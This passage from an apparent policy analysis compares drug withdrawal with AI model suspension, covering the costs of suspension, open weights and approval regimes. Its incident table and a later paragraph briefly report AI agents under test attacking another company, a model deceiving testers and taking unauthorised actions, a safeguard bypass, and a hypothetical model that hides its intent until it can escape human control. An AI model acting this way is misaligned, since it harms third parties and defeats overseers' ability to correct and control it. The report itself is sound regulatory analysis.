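| Fable 5, 2026 | A safeguard bypass | The US government issued its order three days after launch | 19 days | New classifier, reporting programme, severity scale, earlier government access |
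| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | Agents under test attacked another company | No product suspension, but OpenAI halted some research soon after detection | Two weeks for some training, longer for the largest run | Wider monitoring, stronger isolation, rules for stopping tests |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Deception and unauthorised actions in internal tests | OpenAI cancelled the release before launch | No release date | A promise to improve the safety of future models |

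Products came back quickly when the developer could isolate the fault. X could restrict one feature of Grok, OpenAI could restore an older GPT-4o, and Anthropic could add a classifier without retraining the model. Cruise could also repair its software, but it had to convince regulators that its reports were trustworthy. A short suspension may therefore mean only that the fault was easy to repair or block, and is weak evidence of how dangerous it was.

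After the order against Fable 5, Anthropic quickly repaired a bypass that may have mattered little. The Hugging Face break-in brought no product suspension, but OpenAI then made costly changes to monitoring and isolation. These cases do not show that suspensions produce worse safety measures, because the break-in exposed a more serious fault and OpenAI had more to repair whatever the government did. Anthropic had also strengthened Fable 5's safeguards before launch, which left less room for improvement afterwards.

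In all five cases where something went wrong outside a planned test, the developer announced new safety measures. This is weak evidence that incidents cause safety investment, because AI developers frequently announce such measures anyway. If each developer had an 80% chance (an invented figure) of announcing one in any given month, regardless of incidents, the chance that all five would do so within a month would be 0.8⁵, or about one in three.

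The six cases are not independent. Three involve OpenAI, and two of those came within three months, while the company was also dealing with investigations, staff departures and plans for a share sale. The list also leaves out faults that developers repaired without telling anyone. The public cases could therefore make developers' handling of faults look worse than it is, if faults that are handled well attract less attention, or better than it is, if developers succeed in hiding faults.

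Comparing developers would help, but the obvious comparisons are flawed. The order against Fable 5 applied only to Anthropic, so OpenAI might have served as a comparison, but the government restricted GPT-5.6 two weeks later. The European Commission's power to withdraw models began on the same day for every developer it covers, so there is no similar group of developers that doesn't face the threat of withdrawal.

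## Which patterns in the drug record should AI regulators expect?

Like drug regulators, AI regulators should expect to struggle to trace common harms to a product and to withdraw one that people rely on. But they have much less time to act. A drug can sell for decades, so its maker still loses future sales if it is withdrawn six years after the first report of harm, whereas an AI model may have left the market by then. Developers can also repair a model much faster than a drug company can find a new drug, so suspensions are shorter and do less damage to their business.

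### Repairs within days

*Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) points out that drugs usually have a stable chemical composition, while AI systems keep changing. A drug company cannot repair a harmful molecule, but the developers of GPT-4o, Grok and Fable 5 each changed their product within about three weeks.

Quick repairs reduce what a firm loses in a suspension, so they weaken its reason to prevent incidents. Firms also have a reason to choose a narrow fix if it gets the product back on the market sooner. Suppose a model makes $5 billion a year in profit, and its developer can either add a filter for the reported fault in two weeks or retrain the model to remove the underlying cause in three months. If the regulator would accept either, retraining costs the developer about $1 billion more in lost profit. A regulator could let the model return with the filter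 on condition that the developer retrains it later. But drug companies had not started most of the follow-up studies they had promised the FDA, so the condition would need a deadline and a penalty.

On the other hand, cheap repairs can make a developer more willing to look for dangers and disclose them.

Frequent changes to AI models also make evidence go out of date. Patients who took a drug over twenty years all took the same molecule, but an AI incident from last month may involve a version of the model that no longer exists. The developer can then argue, sometimes correctly, that the current version is safe.

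### What an 18-day suspension is worth

Suppose a regulator suspends the $5 billion model for 18 days, about as long as Fable 5 was offline. In millions of dollars, the developer loses

5,000 × 18 / 365 ≈ 247

If every incident leads to an immediate suspension, the developer spends 20·ln(247/100), or about $18 million, on prevention under the earlier formula. That spending lowers the probability of an incident from 20% to 8%, but it is less than a day and a half of the model's profit.

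The threat has to be fairly reliable to have even this effect. If fewer than about 41% of incidents lead to a suspension, the developer spends nothing on prevention. It also spends nothing if it can repair any fault within a week, because a week's suspension costs only $96 million.

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an Out of Control article against copying drug regulation, says that AI models often last only 10 to 15 months. If the model in the example is on sale for a year before its successor replaces it, and the developer discounts future losses at 15% a year, delay has the following effect.

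| When the suspension starts | Days of profit lost | Expected penalty ($ million) | Spending on prevention ($ million) | Probability of an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately after launch | 18 | 247 | 18 | 8% |
| After six months | 18 | 229 | 17 | 9% |
| Ten days before the successor arrives | 10 | 118 | 3 | 17% |
| After the successor arrives | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |

A delay of a few months barely weakens the threat of suspension, but the threat loses its force if the suspension would come after the model has been retired. In the study by Lasser and colleagues, half of the safety withdrawals came more than two years after the drug's introduction. An AI model would be retired well before then.

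A regulator could preserve the threat of suspension by applying it to any successor with the same fault. This is reasonable because developers often reuse training data and methods, so a new model may have the old one's problems. But the regulator would have to test the successor, and drug regulators have been slow to extend a warning from one drug to related drugs, as they were with the beta-blockers.

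The $247 million covers only lost profit during the suspension. Customers may also leave for good, and investors may expect lawsuits or further suspensions, as Merck's investors did after Vioxx. If these effects doubled the developer's loss, it would spend about $32 million on prevention instead of $18 million.

### Tracing harm to a model

AI developers can record what their models do, which drug companies cannot do for pills. If a model helps with a cyberattack, the logs may contain the attacker's requests and the model's responses. That makes such incidents easier to trace to the model, just as liver failure is easier to trace to a drug than a heart attack is, and gives developers good reason to prevent them.

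The developer holds the logs and may delete them or choose not to examine them. *Beyond Training* (2026) recommends drug side-effect reporting as a model for monitoring AI, partly because the regulator runs the reporting system and need not rely on a company that has reason to hide problems. Most reports would concern minor problems, so the system would have to be good at identifying the few severe ones.

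Logs help much less with harms spread thinly over many people. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, list political polarisation and false information among the possible harms of AI, and cite research on whether it weakens people's thinking skills. Harm to mental health is similarly hard to trace, because a transcript may show that a chatbot encouraged someone's delusions but not whether that person would have become ill anyway. The best evidence would link chatbot use to later health, but different organisations hold the two sets of data, a problem that *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) raises for medical AI.

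Developers could test for these harms by giving a random half of their users a different version of a model and comparing the results. The heart-attack example needed about 320,000 people, and a popular chatbot has far more users than that. However, only the developer can easily run such a test, and it may prefer not to know the result, because a bad one could lead to a suspension. Harms that take years to appear would also be hard to trace to one model. If chatbots weaken children's writing over five years, those children will probably have used several generations of models from more than one company, and a regulator would struggle to tell which model to suspend.

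Trout expects a similar problem in court when many AI agents interact and cause harm together. Without changes to the law, developers are unlikely to be liable for some of these harms because victims could not show whose agent was responsible.

AI healthcare tools often lack plans for monitoring after release, even when a drug regulator oversees them. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had such a plan.

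### Customers who depend on a model

*Safe before sale* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023) warns that when many businesses build products on one model, a single fault can spread to all of those products. That is a reason to suspend a dangerous model quickly, but suspending it also interrupts every product built on it. After the Fable 5 order, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that such unpredictable decisions can disrupt businesses worldwide. Business customers know what they stand to lose and can lobby, much as patients did for alosetron and Elevidys. Regulators should expect this pressure, and developers will expect regulators to give in to it sometimes.

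Many AI customers can switch to a rival's model, but few patients with a rare disease have another drug to switch to. A good substitute makes a regulator more willing to suspend a product, as it did with troglitazone, and makes the suspension more costly for the developer. The threat of suspension therefore weakens as a developer's lead over its rivals grows, and the model furthest ahead may also have the most dangerous abilities.

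A regulator can reduce the disruption by suspending a model for only some customers, as the US government did when it let selected organisations resume using Mythos 5 before others. This works only while the developer controls access to the model.

Ottaviani and Wickelgren also study when a regulator should promise in advance not to review an approval. Such a promise would remove a developer's reason to make its model hard to withdraw, but it would be risky for AI because much of the information about a model's dangers arrives only after release.

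### Competition between developers

Delaying a launch is an expensive way for an AI developer to invest in safety. In the 18-day example, a developer that spends nothing on prevention expects to lose 20% of $247 million, or $49 million, which is less than four days of profit. If the successor's launch date is already fixed, each day the current model is delayed costs a day of profit, so the developer would refuse to postpone it by four days, even for tests that were certain to remove the danger.

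Patents protect a new drug from identical copies for years, but an AI developer's lead may last only weeks. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes several models of races between developers. Armstrong and colleagues (2016) showed that a large reward for arriving first can weaken safety incentives. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) found that dividing the industry among more firms moves resources towards speed. In a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms race indefinitely if the risk is low but not if it is high. Restraint is harder to maintain when they can hide their AI systems' abilities.

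Unlike a shared disaster, a suspension hurts one firm and helps its rivals. This gives each developer its own reason to be careful, but the loss has to be large compared with the reward for winning the race, and a few weeks offline may not be enough.

Some kinds of competition favour safety. Tsoy finds that a provider generally invests more in safety when the businesses that use its model compete with each other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that rivals copy a company's responsible practices once those practices start drawing job candidates away from them. Amodei is not a neutral source, because he runs a company that recruits on its reputation for safety, but his argument is plausible for practices that candidates can see and compare.

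### Models that nobody can recall

In 1937, an American company sold a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, that contained a poisonous chemical used as antifreeze. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for AI approval rules, the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists, who recovered the remaining 234 gallons. More than 100 people had died, but the recovered medicine could not harm anyone else.

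No regulator could do this for an *open-weight* model, because anyone can download it and make more copies, whereas a medicine eventually runs out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. The company quickly reversed an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, but it cannot take back gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face.

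A regulator could still order websites to stop hosting a dangerous model, and the Ada Lovelace Institute recommends that hosts have a duty to restrict or retire harmful models. Removal would make the model harder to find. But a developer that earns nothing from the copies would lose little money, so the threat of removal gives it almost no reason to prevent the danger. Threatening to withdraw the developer's paid products might work better, if the law allowed it.

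Attribution is harder too. Nobody can monitor all the copies, and users can switch off any filters that come with the model. They can also train it further to remove its safeguards. Casper and colleagues report that people have already done this to thousands of text models. A harmful model may be the work of several people in different countries, which makes it hard to decide who is responsible.

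Prevention therefore has to happen before release. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, which in one project took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which this filtering significantly reduced a model's knowledge of biological threats, and one in which it failed on gpt-oss. Users can undo any safeguard with enough further training, so developers can only make removal slow and expensive.

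Another precaution is to delay releasing the weights. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that developers first offer a model with controlled access, and publish the weights only if no substantial harm emerges over a sufficient period. A threat of suspension can work during this stage. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) acknowledges that once the weights are public, a developer that discovers an unacceptable danger cannot reverse the release, and society has to find other defences.

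### A catastrophe without earlier warnings

Vioxx probably caused tens of thousands of heart attacks, but they were spread over five years, so an earlier withdrawal would have prevented many of them. Withdrawal is much less useful if a single incident does most of the damage.

Suppose an AI model would cause eleven incidents in random order, ten minor and one catastrophic. A regulator that withdraws the model after the first incident has a 9% chance of acting too late. If it waits for five incidents, as a drug regulator might while evidence accumulates, the chance rises to 45%. Acting on near misses would reduce the risk, but only if they involve the same danger as the catastrophe. A regulator may learn little from a series of minor bypasses about whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon.

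Some catastrophes may happen without smaller incidents first. If a model behaved well until it had a real opportunity to escape human control, regulators would have nothing to act on beforehand. Withdrawing it afterwards could not repair the damage, and might not stop the model if copies had spread.

The threat of withdrawal is also a weak deterrent in this case, because a developer may expect a catastrophe to ruin it whether or not a regulator withdraws its model. To prevent such a disaster, a regulator has to be able to act on test results or other evidence before an incident.

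### The case for approval before release

Drug approval in the United States grew out of disasters. Congress required evidence of safety in 1938, after Elixir Sulfanilamide, and strengthened the rules in 1962, after thalidomide. Supporters of an approval process for AI want it in place before a comparable disaster.

*Certified Safe* proposes a process modelled mainly on aircraft certification. A developer would need the regulator's permission before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. During training, the developer and regulator would agree on the safety requirements and an experiment to test each one. The developer would then run the experiments, and the regulator would check the results and set conditions for the model's use.

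Approval covers the cases that withdrawal handles worst. It does not require an earlier incident, and it can stop dangerous weights from becoming public. It also rewards developers for preventing harms that nobody could later trace to a model, provided that tests can detect them. The Ada Lovelace Institute would put the burden of proof on developers, so that they could no longer profit from leaving safety questions unanswered.

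Approval would also make the government's decisions more predictable. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, argues that the Fable 5 order came from an improvised process and points out that the government treated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 very differently despite its similar abilities. Sexton wants mandatory vetting of the most powerful models and at least $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, which now has $15 million.

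Several prominent figures have called for something similar. In May, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that models should be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" before release (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) called for testing and audits like those for aircraft, with power to block or reverse a release. In October, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton proposed an FDA-style system (Shibu, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*, 2026).

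### The case for acting afterwards

The main objection to approval is delay. A three-month review would take up a quarter of the sales period of a model sold for one year, and would cost the developer in the example $1.25 billion. The public would also have to wait for the benefits. Out of Control's article reports that the FDA approved the heart drug propranolol three years after it became available in Europe, and cites estimates that delays to this and similar drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. Developers could shorten the wait by starting the review during training, as *Certified Safe* proposes, but they would still have to test the finished model.

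Requiring approval can also make firms investigate too much. Figueroa and colleagues find that a firm may spend more on learning how harmful its product is than is best for society if it earns nothing from the product until it proves this. In the earlier example of a firm choosing whether to investigate, such a rule would make the firm devote half of its resources to investigating, giving it a 50% chance of finishing the product and a 50% chance of learning how harmful it is. These outcomes differ greatly from those under a rule that leaves unproven products on sale.

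| Rule | Product with mild harm on sale | Product with severe harm on sale | No product on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unproven products stay on sale | 60% | 28% | 12% |
| Firm must prove mild harm first | 15% | 0% | 85% |

The approval rule keeps every severely harmful product off the market but loses three-quarters of the acceptable ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the severe harm is. The example exaggerates this loss for a firm that can hire more testers without taking staff away from development, and it assumes that the firm's tests are always correct.

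Real tests of AI models are much less reliable. AEI, a conservative think tank, notes that developers cannot predict or eliminate their models' false statements, and argues that a government certificate would give a false sense of security. A 2026 opinion article in Fortune says regulators focus too much on test results and too little on how systems behave in use. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts part of this criticism. The FDA usually judges a medical device for a narrow purpose, while a general-purpose model has too many uses to test.

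Experts also disagree about which risks are acceptable. LawAI, a legal research group, argues that an approval agency has to settle this question in advance, whereas liability assigns responsibility after harm occurs. This is an advantage of liability for ordinary, traceable injuries, but it doesn't help with a catastrophe that no company could pay for or with harms that no court could trace to a particular model.

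Opponents also warn that approval would favour large companies, which can pay lawyers and withstand delays, and would give officials a way to punish companies they dislike. But the Fable 5 case shows that governments can misuse improvised suspensions too. The Cato Institute calls drug-style approval deeply flawed, yet considers the White House's informal process worse in some ways, because a formal system at least requires officials to publish their reasons and allow appeals. On this point it agrees with Sexton, who wants much stricter regulation.

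The White House soon retreated from Hassett's proposal. It postponed the planned order, whose leaked draft had put the National Security Agency in charge of classified evaluations, according to Tech Policy Press. The order Trump signed in June made testing voluntary.

### Combining approval and withdrawal

Regulators can also approve a limited release and decide on a wider one later. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this can be the best policy when nobody is sure how harmful a model is and developers may be too optimistic. The regulator either allows immediate release or requires a test on a small group of users, and uses the test results to decide whether to approve a full release or withdraw the model. A tax on expected harm would not work as well, because the regulator cannot observe what each developer believes and so cannot set the right rate.

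In their model, the chance that a test produces useful information is

(number of test users / number needed for certainty)^α

where α is between 0 and 1. Suppose certainty takes a million users and α is 0.5. A test on 10,000 users then has a 10% chance of producing useful information, although it exposes only 1% as many people. A test on 250,000 has a 50% chance. Anthropic's restricted release of an earlier Mythos model in April 2026 was a voluntary version of this approach.

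A limited test is suited to finding faults that appear quickly in ordinary use. It may miss a rare catastrophe, or harms such as polarisation that emerge only when many people use a model. It also has to be reversible, so it cannot include publishing the model's weights.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would give the US government a clearer power to suspend models. Private auditors licensed by the government would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk, and the Secretary of Commerce could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. The bill would let the government act before an incident, but Sexton objects that it would not require anyone to decide before release whether a model is safe. Developers would also pay the auditors, who might hesitate to report a customer.

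The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* discusses another possibility, a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Such a body could probably hire experts and update its rules faster than a government agency, but it would need enough independence to act against the companies it oversees.

Rules that apply before release can also make later suspensions faster. Experts convened for the AI Now Institute's *FDA for AI* (2024) concluded that requiring developers to keep records would provide "legal hooks" for enforcement after release. If a regulator already has a model's test results and known weaknesses on file, it can establish sooner whether a new incident comes from a fault the developer knew about. For a model that sells for only a year, acting a few months sooner could determine whether the suspension costs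 the developer anything.
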